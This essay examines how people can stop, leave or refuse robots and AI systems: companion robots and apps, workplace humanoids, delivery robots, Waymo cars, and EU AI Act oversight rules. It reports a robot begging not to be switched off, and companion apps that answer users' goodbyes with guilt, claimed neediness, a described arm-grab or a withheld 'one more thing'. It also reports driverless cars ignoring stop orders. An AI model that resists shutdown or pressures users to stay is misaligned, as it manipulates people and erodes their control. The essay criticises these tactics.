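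Some of the same researchers had found no difference in a version of Milgram's experiment. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), either a robot or a person ordered volunteers to give shocks, and 90% went to the end of the scale with each. The shocks were fake, and the scale stopped at the tenth button, marked 150 volts, because current rules allow no more (Science in Poland). Because nearly everyone obeyed in both cases, the experiment could hardly have detected a difference between the robot and the person.

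These results show that many people who are free to stop will carry on when a robot presses them, even after hearing repeatedly that they may leave. The results do not support the idea that people obey robots as readily as they obey each other. Practice in stopping the robot may work better than another reminder that they can, so a hospital or employer could have each new user stop it once while somebody in charge watches and approves.

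### A robot that asks to stay on

A robot may influence people more as a peer than as an authority figure. Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat found in 2021 that a NAO robot changed people's answers more often when it acted as a peer than when it controlled their rewards and penalties.

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested whether people would find it harder to turn off a robot that was friendly or that objected. They analysed the behaviour of 85 people, nearly all students, with an average age of 23. Each person spent about ten minutes with a NAO robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants, but only recorded the answers of others. A researcher in another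 room chose its replies.

A voice over a loudspeaker then told the participant that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged about half the participants not to, and said it was scared of staying in the dark. Thirteen of these 43 people left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent.

The people who did switch the robot off waited an average of 10 seconds if it had objected and 4.7 seconds if it had not. They hesitated longest, for about 14 seconds, when a robot that had been businesslike until then pleaded with them. Horstmann and colleagues think the plea clashed with the impression these people had formed of the robot. Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they did not want to act against its will.

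Ten minutes is too short for much attachment to form, and the friendlier conversation made no significant difference to the decision. The experiment is therefore evidence about the effect of a plea, and only indirect evidence about an owner's bond with a robot after years of living with it. The participants also had nothing to lose by leaving the robot on, and someone whose sleeve was caught in a robot would presumably be less sympathetic. There appears to be no close replication with older people or in people's own homes.

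People also had trouble using the off button, although a researcher had explained it beforehand. Half of the 71 people who tried to turn the robot off needed more than one attempt, and eleven participants needed the experimenter's help. In an urgent situation, this difficulty would add to any time already lost to hesitation.

People easily set aside their sympathy for a robot when someone else is in charge. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier study in which every participant followed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer, many of them laughing. That robot was much simpler than NAO, but the result suggests that a carer who says "go ahead, turn it off" could undo much of the effect of a robot's plea to stay on. People who live alone with a robot don't have this help.

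### Companion apps at the moment of goodbye

The best evidence about products that discourage people from leaving comes from companion apps, which have no body. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six apps that offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. They had a language model write the user's side of 1,200 short conversations, ended each with a goodbye, and recorded the reply. Five of the apps answered 374 of 1,000 goodbyes with emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint of something the user would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which aims to improve wellbeing, used no such pressure in its 200 replies, so a companion app can function without these tactics.

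De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a bot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye message, and received one of six replies. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 0.2 | 16 |
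| It says it exists only for the user and needs them | 0.9 | 42 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 |
| A complaint that the user has not answered | 1.5 | 55 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained many of the extra messages after the other replies. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, even when the bot had just pretended to grab them.

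The participants were paid volunteers who said goodbye when the researchers told them to, so they may have cared less about leaving than someone who needed to be elsewhere. Even the most effective reply delayed people by only about a minute and a half, and the experiment could not show the effect of hearing such replies every night for a year. De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the companies intended the tactics or they emerged from the way the models learned.

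### What a body would change

A robot could make these tactics stronger. A person can close an app in a second, but a robot can follow her to the door or stand in front of it. A message in an app that describes grabbing someone's arm is unpleasant fiction, but it would be an assault if a robot actually grabbed someone's arm.

A robot also seems to have more influence when it is physically present. In 2011, Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues found that people were more likely to carry out an odd request, such as throwing a book into the rubbish, when the robot was in the room than when it appeared on a screen. In 2018, Agrawal and Williams placed a PR2 robot as a guard at the exit of a building. About 60% of people followed its instructions, though nobody had told them that it had any authority.

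In other ways a body makes leaving easier. A robot stays behind when its owner goes out, whereas a phone goes with her and can message her all day. A robot's battery also runs down. The humanoids that the Chinese company UBTech announced in June 2026 run for two to four hours on a charge.

UBTech sells these robots as emotional companions and had taken more than 13,361 advance orders within about a week, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026). The company says their language model can recognise more than 20 emotions with over 90% accuracy. That could help a robot leave a tired person alone, or choose the moment when a plea to stay would work best. UBTech insists that the robots are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners", but this does not establish how they behave when someone says goodnight. Researchers could cheaply repeat the goodbye experiment with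 such a robot, and should do so before many more are in people's homes.

### When persuasion undermines the choice to leave

A care robot should sometimes try to change a person's mind. If a woman is about to go out without taking her heart tablets, the robot should remind her. This leaves her choice intact, because the reminder is true and concerns her own interests, and she can ignore it and go. The robot would interfere with her choice if it gave her a false reason to stay, such as saying it will be lonely, or if it repeated a true one until she gave in.

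The hint about "one more thing" is harder to judge. It may be true, and it is gentler than a plea meant to make someone feel guilty. But the robot is withholding information to delay someone who has said she is leaving, when it could have told her earlier or could tell her next time. Customers are also least likely to punish this tactic. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people who read the hint were no more inclined to quit the app or criticise it than people who read a neutral goodbye, although they rated the hint as more manipulative. Companies that wait for complaints will therefore hear little about this tactic, even though it is their most effective.

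A companion robot can say "don't go yet" as a friend would, but without meaning it. Park (박형빈, 2026), a Korean professor of ethics education writing in ZDNet Korea, uses the philosopher Paul Grice's account of communication to explain why this matters. Comforting words move us because we recognise the speaker's concern behind them, and the robot has no such concern. This makes its plea misleading even if no engineer set out to deceive anyone. The plea usually serves the company, which earns more from subscriptions and advertising when conversations last longer.

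The experiments give little reason to expect that reminding people the robot is a machine would help much. Horstmann's participants had watched a researcher explain the robot's power button, Cormier's knew that NAO was a robot, and De Freitas's knew that they were talking to an AI. People can know that something is a machine and still feel rude ignoring it. A reminder may help a child or a confused adult who believes that the robot will suffer, but it could distress a lonely person who already knows that it is a machine.

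Changing what the robot does is more promising. When NAO stayed silent, 41 of 42 people tried to switch it off, and most people left the chatbot when it just said goodbye. A companion robot should therefore say goodbye when the user does, and never object to being switched off. It should give any safety warning only once. "Stop" should work without a conversation or an "are you sure?" prompt. These rules take away nothing the user wants, and a company could build them in before any law required it.

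### When the maker takes the robot away

People who become attached to a robot can also lose it against their will. In December 2024 the American company Embodied told customers that it was closing after an investment fell through. It made Moxie, a talking companion robot for children that cost about $800. Moxie depended on the company's servers, so parents had to explain to their children that it would soon stop working. Embodied later released software that let technically skilled owners run the robot from their own computers.

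Changing an AI companion can hurt its users even when the product remains available. De Freitas and colleagues note that users of the app Replika reported reactions resembling grief when it removed its erotic role-play feature. Park cites research in which people who lost an AI companion compared the loss to that of a loved one and felt betrayed by the developer. Chinese rules issued in 2026 cover emotional functions and the ending of relationships with AI companions.

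The right to stop a robot belongs to the people near it. A maker who can switch off a companion robot remotely has a different kind of power, which grows with the owner's attachment. Someone who cannot bear to lose a robot will accept a higher subscription price or worse privacy terms. In republican political theory, this power counts as domination even if the company never exploits it.

Companies sometimes need this power. A robot with a dangerous fault should be stopped even if its owner loves it, and a bankrupt firm cannot run servers forever. But a company that sells companionship should plan for its own closure. It could design the robot to keep its basic functions without a server, let owners save its memories, and put money aside to keep the service running for several months after announcing the closure. A child could then say goodbye at a time her parents choose. A robot dog that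 plays and responds to its name could quite feasibly work offline. This is harder for a robot whose conversation depends on a large language model in a data centre, and buyers should know this before they pay.

### The case for leaving attachment alone

Some people know exactly what a companion robot is and want one anyway. They can point out that nobody stops adults from loving a car, talking to a houseplant or spending their evenings with characters in novels. A robot may also do them good, since earlier research by De Freitas and colleagues, who are not advocates for the industry, found that AI companions reduced loneliness. On this view, rules against attachment are paternalistic because they override a competent adult's choice for her own supposed benefit.

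The objection rightly counts against bans and against officials deciding how much affection for a machine is healthy. Park argues that robots should not quietly shape old people's feelings and routines, and bases this on Ronald Dworkin's idea of moral independence, a person's right to decide for herself what makes a life good. The same right protects an old man who has thought about it and prefers his robot to the lunch club. His family may dislike this, and they can keep inviting him, but they should not take the robot away.

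The charge of paternalism mostly fails against rules about goodbyes. Most of the people who stayed to argue with De Freitas's chatbot had said again that they were leaving, so a rule against pressure at that moment enforces their decision. The charge has some force for an adult who enjoys a clinging, dramatic character, as people enjoy sad films. A company could let her deliberately choose such a character, provided that the pleading never delays the stop command and that she can turn it off permanently.

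Children have a weaker claim than adults to choose such a robot for themselves. *Experts warn of new risks as humanoid robots enter personal spaces* (Yap, 2026) reports concern that children and older people are especially prone to emotional attachment. Grouping them together is a mistake, because most older people are competent adults. When someone else consents for a person with dementia, that person's own assent or dissent still needs attention, but age alone is no reason to protect people from a robot they like.

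The hardest case is a person who freely chose her robot but now depends on it so much that each evening she wants to leave and doesn't. Neither her original choice nor her latest decision to stay is clear evidence of what she wants. She could set a limit in advance, for example by telling the robot to say goodnight at eleven and go to its charger. The maker should be required to offer that setting, and the robot should not try to talk her out of it as eleven approaches.

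## Workers and passers-by who did not choose the robot

A hospital can ask a patient before a robot lifts her, and a host can ask a guest before using one around them. But a car factory cannot run separate assembly lines for workers who accept a humanoid and workers who don't, and nobody can ask every pedestrian before a delivery robot sets off. Someone else has to give permission for them. A union may agree to a robot for a whole workforce, and a city or state agency may license one for everybody who uses the street.

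Collective permission of this kind is hard to avoid, but the people who give it may not be the ones the robot can hurt. It is fair only if it does much of what personal consent does. Before the robot arrives, those who decide need to know what it does, what it records and how it has failed. They should answer to everyone who will be near it, including people with little influence, such as an agency cleaner or a blind pedestrian. They must be able to refuse, attach conditions, and withdraw permission when the facts change. Each person must also keep some power to get away from the robot and to stop it when it endangers her, because her colleagues' vote does not protect her if, for example, the robot catches her sleeve.

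### Why an employee's consent is weak

Suppose a warehouse manager asks a packer to sign a form accepting a robot at the next bench. She needs the wage, and the manager writes her appraisal and sets her shifts. Her signature shows that she read the form, but it is weak evidence that she wants the robot there. In its 2020 guidelines, the European Data Protection Board takes a similar view of personal data, calling it problematic for employers to rely on employees' consent because employees are unlikely to give it freely.

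A robot working beside the packer can observe and record her all day. In a column for ZDNet Korea (2026), Park, the ethics professor who criticised companion robots' pleas, describes a factory humanoid as a potential mobile surveillance device that captures hand movements, breaks and slight hesitations. Park also draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people cannot fully put into words. Physical AI is designed to learn such skill from sensor data, so the packer might help to train the machine that replaces her.

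Park asks for advance notice of what the sensors collect, workers' consent to that collection, and human review when an algorithm assesses someone's performance. The notice and review would help, but individual consent would add little, for the same reason that the packer's signature adds little, so limits that the workforce negotiates together would protect workers better.

### The right to leave a dangerous job

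Workers do have one individual right that no manager or union can sign away. Convention 155 (1981) of the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour, protects a worker who leaves a situation that she reasonably believes presents an imminent and serious danger to her life or health. She has to report the danger to her supervisor at once, and her employer cannot require her to return while it continues. In 2022 the organisation made this a fundamental convention, which means its principles bind even member states that have not ratified it.

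The EU's Directive 89/391, its basic law on safety at work, forbids employers to disadvantage workers who leave their workstation when they face serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. It also protects a worker who cannot reach a supervisor and deals with such a danger herself, unless she acts carelessly or negligently. A packer who hits the emergency stop because a robot has caught a colleague's arm should therefore be protected from punishment, even if she halts the whole line.

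American rules are narrower. A federal regulation protects a worker who refuses a task only if she reasonably fears death or serious injury, acts in good faith, has no reasonable alternative and has no time to get the danger removed through an official inspection. She must also have asked her employer to fix the problem, where possible. The Supreme Court upheld the regulation in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). Two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a wire-mesh screen high above a factory floor, less than two weeks after a colleague fell through it and died. Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them in writing.

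The Whirlpool workers knew about the death, but a dangerous robot can be harder to recognise, because a machine with faulty new software looks the same as it did the day before. If a humanoid gouged a refrigerator door, as Robert Gruendel alleges happened at Figure, an employee who saw it would have good reason to leave, but someone on the next shift who hadn't heard about it wouldn't know to be afraid. Employers should therefore have to tell everyone who works near a robot about its near misses and about software updates that change how it moves.

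None of these rules helps a worker who dislikes being watched by a robot or expects it to take her job.

### Consultation and German works councils

Workers have more influence before a robot arrives. Directive 89/391 requires employers planning new technology to consult workers or their representatives about how the choice of equipment will affect health and safety. A representative could ask to see the robot's stopping tests or propose a different place for the stop button. After consulting them, the employer can still go ahead despite their objections.

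German law gives workers more power over monitoring. In a workplace with at least five permanent employees, the staff can elect a works council, which represents them separately from any union. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has applied this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A humanoid robot that uses cameras and logs its work almost certainly qualifies. If the employer and the council cannot agree, a conciliation board decides, with members from both sides and a neutral chair.

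An agreement might let the robot use its cameras to avoid people but require it to delete the images within minutes. It might also forbid managers to use the robot's logs to compare workers' speed, and require new negotiations whenever an update adds a new kind of recording. Such an agreement comes much closer to specific and revocable consent than a form that each worker signs. Since 2021, works councils that have to assess AI have also been able to bring in an outside expert more easily at the employer's expense, which matters because few assembly workers can judge a robot's data flows.

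The council can veto monitoring but not the robot itself. If robots lead to large job cuts, the council can negotiate compensation but cannot forbid the cuts. Many workplaces, especially small ones, have no council because nobody has organised an election.

Employers can fairly object that long talks delay machines that would help people, such as a robot that does the heaviest lifting. A short trial under agreed limits would answer much of this objection, because workers could try the robot before deciding and the employer could learn whether it works before reaching a final agreement.

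### Injuries and the pace of work

Workers' representatives also need to know which harms to bargain about. Robots seem to prevent many injuries. In *Industrial robots, workers' safety, and health* (2022), Rania Gihleb and colleagues compared American local labour markets with different numbers of industrial robots. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure to robots (a measure of how much areas typically differed) reduced work-related injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 workers. But areas with more robots also had more drug- or alcohol-related deaths and more mental health problems. The researchers also found 4% less physical strain and 5% less disability in German data, but no significant effect on mental health.

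These regional averages do not show what happens to someone who works beside a robot. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (2025), by Gordon Burtch and colleagues, compares Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Severe injuries were about 40% less frequent in the robotic warehouses, but less severe ones were about 77% more frequent. The robots bring shelves to the workers, who no longer walk long distances but repeat the same few movements, often to meet higher targets.

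A robot is more likely to harm workers through the pace of work than by hitting them. Besides collision risks, a union should therefore bargain over who sets the pace and whether a worker with a sore shoulder can slow the robot down without losing pay.

### Hyundai's union and the Atlas robot

The best-known dispute over humanoids at work is in South Korea. In January 2026, Hyundai Motor Group presented Atlas, a humanoid made by Boston Dynamics, an American company it controls. Hyundai planned to use Atlas at its plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028. Later that month, the union of Hyundai's Korean workers declared that "not a single Atlas robot" would enter a factory without an agreement between labour and management. *Optimus joins Tesla’s line, but Atlas can’t even cross Hyundai’s plant* (Chea, 2026) reports that the union expected robots to give the company an excuse not to hire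 people.

Chea presents the union mainly as an obstacle. Tesla has no company-wide union, so it can introduce its own humanoid without such talks. Susanne Bieller, general secretary of the International Federation of Robotics, told Chea that German unions understand the benefits of humanoids and support them. The article's examples do little to confirm this. The BMW plant it describes is in South Carolina and the Mercedes-Benz plant is in Hungary, so neither had to win over a German works council.

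Formal pay talks at Hyundai began on 6 May 2026. By June, the union was preparing to use a strike to win job protection against the Atlas robot (Lee, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, 2026). On 21 August it began its first full-scale strike in ten years. Its strikes that year totalled 60 hours and disrupted production for about 120 hours across two shifts, according to *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (The Korea Times, 2026). Hyundai lost output of around 55,200 vehicles, worth more than 2.3 trillion won in sales.

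The two sides reached a tentative deal on 25 August, and the union's members approved it six days later. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor union approves wage deal* reports that 61.5% of the 31,166 members who voted were in favour. Hyundai agreed to raise pay, hire 500 technical workers between 2027 and 2028, and drop its damages claims against the union.

The union won much less on robots than it had demanded in January. Hyundai promised to share information about new projects. The two sides also agreed to discuss employment further when the company introduces new businesses, according to The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor's South Korean union approves wage deal* (2026). The reported terms amount to consultation, backed by the threat of another strike, and do not require the union's consent before Atlas enters a factory.

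Three weeks after the vote, Hyundai had a fully operating centre in Georgia that trains Atlas in a copy of a car factory. The group plans to use about 25,000 of the robots on Hyundai and Kia lines worldwide over the next few years (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*). No separate agreement on Atlas appears to have been reached by early December 2026, so the main disagreement remains open.

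The union has bargaining power, but it cannot bargain for everyone who will work near Atlas. The first workers due to work near the robot are in Georgia, and the Korean union does not represent them. People Hyundai would have hired if it had not bought robots have no vote either. The deal also applies to the more than one-third of voting members who did not support it. A majority can reasonably accept a bonus in exchange for dropping an objection to robots, but it should not be able to trade away any worker's right to leave when a robot becomes dangerous.

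### What a passer-by can do about a pavement robot

Pedestrians have no union or pay talks through which to negotiate over robots. Someone who meets a delivery robot can step aside, call the company if the robot displays a phone number, or complain to the city. They usually cannot send the robot away, and they may have to pay for any damage they cause by kicking it.

A pedestrian's protection from delivery robots depends mostly on the conditions under which a government allows them onto the pavement, and these vary widely. In 2017, San Francisco limited permits to three robots per company and nine in the whole city. The robots could travel at no more than three miles an hour, and a human operator had to stay within 30 feet, so a pedestrian who objected could speak to the operator. By contrast, a Pennsylvania law of 2020 allows delivery robots that weigh up to 550 pounds (250 kilograms) when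 empty to travel at up to 12 miles an hour on pavements. A robot moving at that speed needs a much longer distance to stop than one moving at three miles an hour.

San Francisco's conditions suited a small trial, but a company cannot make money if an employee has to walk behind every robot. A permit for a larger fleet could instead require a stop button that anyone can reach, a phone number that someone answers within seconds, and a public record of how often the robots block the way.

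Some pedestrians cannot step aside for a robot. In 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road when she found a delivery robot blocking the ramp up to the pavement, which left her in the road as the traffic lights changed. The university paused its trial of the robots. A blind pedestrian may not know that a quiet robot is there until her cane hits it.

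Permits should forbid robots to wait on ramps, at crossings or anywhere they would leave too little room for a wheelchair. Cities should also ask disabled residents to test a route before robots use it. These measures would be better than a ban, since some disabled people find using a delivery robot easier than going to the shops.

Passers-by have even less control over driverless cars. In 2023, a San Francisco protest group called Safe Street Rebel found that putting a traffic cone on the bonnet would immobilise one. This required no phone call or permission, but the stopped car could block a bus or strand a passenger. People will probably keep inventing such methods if companies give them no proper way to object.

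### A robot that asks strangers for help

Some designers want bystanders to do more than keep out of the way. For a field study at the University of Sydney, described in *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), Yu, Wang and colleagues built a white robot about 60 centimetres high with a sign that read "on delivery". Two researchers controlled it from a distance, driving it up to a puddle full of leaves and stopping it there as if its software could not tell whether the way was safe.

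A pair of lenses on the robot then flipped open. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the puddle and a request for help, and could answer aloud. Yu and colleagues chose this method because people in an earlier study thought it impolite for a robot to ask for help out loud. The team hoped curiosity would draw people in without making them feel obliged.

Individuals or groups helped the robot 29 times in 15.5 hours at three places on the campus. The researchers' foot-traffic estimates imply that about 13,000 people went past. Most did not notice the robot, even after the researchers added a waving flag. A beep added later attracted more glances but hardly any more help.

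The researchers interviewed 21 people who had noticed the robot but walked on. Nine had not realised it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine knew it needed help but left it alone. Five of them thought of it as someone else's property, and one said it would be rude to touch it. Three felt unqualified to help.

A pedestrian who thinks it rude to touch a stuck robot may also hesitate to stop one that is about to roll over a child's foot. The stop button on a robot in a public space should therefore have a label saying that anyone may press it.

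People who helped mostly enjoyed it. They laughed, cheered the robot on and told it to keep going, and nine said they liked having it depend on them. Four cleared the path by hand, and two pushed the robot forward. But the researchers had staged a harmless problem on a campus with no other mobile robots. Someone who passes five stuck robots on the way to work may enjoy helping less, and a company that relies on such help gets free labour from people who never agreed to provide it. A blind passer-by could not have read the request.

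The study's researchers asked permission before interviews, but could not get consent from the passers-by their camera filmed. Their ethics committee approved this, and they blurred identifying features. This compromise is reasonable for 15.5 hours of research, but harder to justify for a commercial robot that films the same street every day, unless the company also deletes the footage quickly.

### How a passenger leaves a Waymo

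A passenger who chose to ride in a driverless taxi may still want to end the ride early. Waymo's *In-car features* tells passengers to tap "Pull over" in the app or on the car's screen. The car then looks for a safe place to stop, and a support agent may call to check that everything is all right. Passengers may adjust their seats, windows and music, but all other physical controls, including the brakes, are off-limits.

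Letting the car choose where to stop is sensible on a fast road, where an instant halt could be deadly. But the passenger then relies on the same software that may be causing the problem. Elliot Slade told CBS News that he and his fiancée were in a Waymo in May 2026 when it drove through a construction zone and sped up while police chased it. He thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the highway and stopped in a residential area.

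Passengers can also be unsure how to get out of a car that has stopped. The Daily Dot describes a video in which riders said they were stuck in a Waymo, and one claimed they got out only after threatening to livestream on social media. Waymo replied that they could have left at any time by pulling the door handle twice, once to unlock the door and once to open it. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Latest Play To Win Over Humans To Driverless Taxis* reports that the doors stay locked after a stop for a technical fault, and that Waymo recommends staying inside until someone has dealt with the fault.

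Waymo may well be right that the riders could have left. But a frightened person may pull the handle once, find the door locked and give up, so the instruction for opening the door should be printed beside the handle. The support agent should repeat it as soon as a passenger says she wants to get out.

### How police and firefighters stop a driverless car

Emergency crews have more control than passengers, but much of it depends on Waymo. According to Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), which covers its Jaguar cars, the car will not drive itself while any door is open. A firefighter can therefore keep a stationary car from driving away by opening a door. If the doors are locked, she can call a hotline to have them opened or, in an emergency, break a window.

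Moving the car is harder. The firefighter has to reach Waymo's staff through the hotline or a button on the steering wheel, say who she is, and ask them to authorise manual driving. Until they do, she cannot change gear, release the parking brake or switch the car off with its start button. The restriction protects passengers from anyone who might climb in and drive away with them, but a car blocking a fire engine may stay there until Waymo's staff answer.

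In July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, told manufacturers that it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, and demanded a solution (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*).

California had already tightened its rules in April. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and companies must then direct their cars to leave within two minutes. Police can issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule. The state is phasing in some of these requirements.

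The electronic closure could help in a fire, because officials can clear many cars with one message instead of opening their doors one by one. But a police officer at a junction can often use only hand signals. In May 2026, a Waymo correctly stopped for an officer who was directing traffic. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the way ahead looked clear, the car drove on without a signal to go and hit another vehicle, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the recall that followed. Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep obeying an order to stop after losing sight of the person who gave it.

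When someone orders a robot to stop, it should stay stopped until someone cancels the order, even if it loses sight of the person who gave it. A human driver stopped by an officer knows that the order still applies when the officer disappears behind a lorry.

### California's freeway ban

A permit is a poor substitute for consent if nobody can withdraw it. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) showed that an agency can withdraw permission quickly. On 9 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a closed part of Route 101. The next day, Rivers reports, another tried to get round highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, though they can still use other roads.

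Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar mistakes and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. Its later recall documents list eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November the company adjusted where its cars could drive, but the three cars entered the construction zone on 9 November. None of these autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury.

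The California DMV has barred Waymo from driving on freeways until the company proves that it can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles safely, according to the L.A. Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Waymo also suspended its freeway service in other states.

Waymo's general safety record is good. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company says its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 185 such crashes instead of roughly 1,025.

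TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study in which Waymo also did better than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. In Los Angeles, crashes involving Waymos tripled in 2025, but the company had put more cars on the road, and its crash rate per mile is falling.

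These figures are a strong reason to let the cars operate. They do not settle whether the cars should have been on freeways in November, because an average over all roads can hide a serious weakness in one place. The people most at risk from that weakness were road workers behind cones in a closed lane, who had not asked for driverless cars and may never ride in one. Human drivers enter closed lanes too, so the fairest comparison would be how often each does so per mile, but Waymo's crash statistics don't include that. Until someone can make that comparison, a ban limited to freeways is proportionate, since it leaves most of the service running.

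Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) argues that permission to operate should depend on how robotaxis handle exceptional situations as well as on their average safety. Manufacturers would have to identify situations in which the normal rules of the road break down, show what their cars do then, and give authorised people a reliable way to intervene. They would also publish a "safety contract" in plain language for everyone who uses the road. A road worker could then find out beforehand whether a driverless car will obey her stop sign.

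The people who live with the cars also need enough information to judge the permit. Luiza Hatlestad, a climate campaigner in San Diego, complains that Waymo has redacted much of what it reports to a state regulator, including where its cars stop away from the kerb and for how long. In *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, Hatlestad (2026) calls for this data to be made public and for a local say over the cars. San Diego's transit board has voted to oppose any Waymo expansion that lacks local oversight.

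Hatlestad would prefer buses and bicycles to robotaxis, but the request for data is fair regardless. Cyclists cannot complain effectively about blocked bike lanes if only the company knows how often its cars block them. A veto for every city is harder to defend, because a taxi that had to stop at every city limit would be of little use. Cities could instead decide where the cars may wait and pick up passengers, while the state decides whether they are safe enough to drive.

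### The child and the soup

The owner of a restaurant may be the only person who agreed to have a robot there. On 14 November 2026, a serving robot was carrying hot beef-rib soup along a corridor in a restaurant in Pocheon, South Korea. A young boy walking towards it looked back and walked into it. The soup spilled onto his arm and caused second-degree burns, according to The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026). Doctors want to check the burn over the next year.

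The boy's guardian said the boy had not been running or playing. The guardian is negotiating with the restaurant's insurer and is reportedly also pursuing a criminal complaint. Some people who saw the footage online blamed the guardian for not watching the boy. Others replied that a family restaurant should expect children to bump into its robots.

The second view is more convincing. Adults should watch their children, but they cannot prevent every backward glance, and the restaurant knew that children and hot soup would share the corridor. The family may have accepted the robot's presence by staying for the meal, but not open bowls of hot soup moving past a small child.

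A stop button would not have helped, because nobody had time to press it. Even a robot that stopped by itself might have spilled the soup, either because it braked sharply or because the boy walked into it anyway. The guardian suggested adding covers or guards and placing hot dishes lower on the robot. A lower shelf would shorten the fall but might put the soup within a toddler's reach. A secure lid would work at any height and costs very little, so restaurants should not let a robot carry hot soup without one.

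## What laws and draft standards require

Whether a robot has a stop button, or lets a person leave without arguing, depends mostly on what the law requires of its manufacturer. The EU and China have written the most detailed requirements, but many of these do not apply yet, and they do not cover some of the robots that people are most likely to meet.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out the human oversight that a high-risk AI system needs. Suppose a hospital buys a robot that stitches tissue by itself while a surgeon watches.

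Paragraph 1 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The surgeon therefore needs a display showing what the robot is doing. Under paragraph 2, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and in misuse the provider could reasonably foresee.

Paragraph 3 ties the amount of oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build safeguards into the robot, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. A provider could therefore leave much of the oversight to surgeons by instructing them in the manual to watch every stitch.

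Paragraph 4 lists what the surgeon must be able to do, so far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) understand the robot's abilities and limits, and monitor it well enough to notice faults;
- (b) remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output;
- (c) interpret that output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the robot, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene, or interrupt the robot with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

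Paragraph 5 applies only to systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits. If a patrol robot matches a passer-by to a watch list, nobody may act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

The stop clause in Article 14 suits robots that fall over without power, because it requires a safe state rather than a power cut. But it sets no time limit for stopping, and a provider might argue that a pause command in an app is a "similar procedure". It also gives control to the supervisor, so it would not give a conscious patient held by a robot her own stop button.

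The clause on over-reliance is even weaker. A provider might try to comply by adding a paragraph of warnings, which would do little to keep supervisors checking. Inserting occasional test faults would probably do more, but the Act does not require it.

Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles cover a supervisor's information, understanding, authority and controls, but neither sets a minimum time for the supervisor to react or a maximum number of machines per person.

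### Which robots count as high-risk

A robot's AI is high-risk if certain product-safety laws cover it and require an outside body to assess it, or if Annex III of the Act lists its purpose.

Surgical robots normally qualify under the law on medical devices. A robot that lifts patients might not, because EU guidance puts patient hoists in the lowest class of medical device, which manufacturers can certify themselves. If regulators treat the robot as a hoist, Article 14 will not apply to it.

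Annex III of the EU AI Act lists recognising emotions from people's faces or voices, and monitoring or evaluating workers, as high-risk uses. UBTech's emotion-reading companion robots would therefore probably be high-risk, and so would a factory humanoid whose software scores the people beside it, regardless of how strong either robot's arms are.

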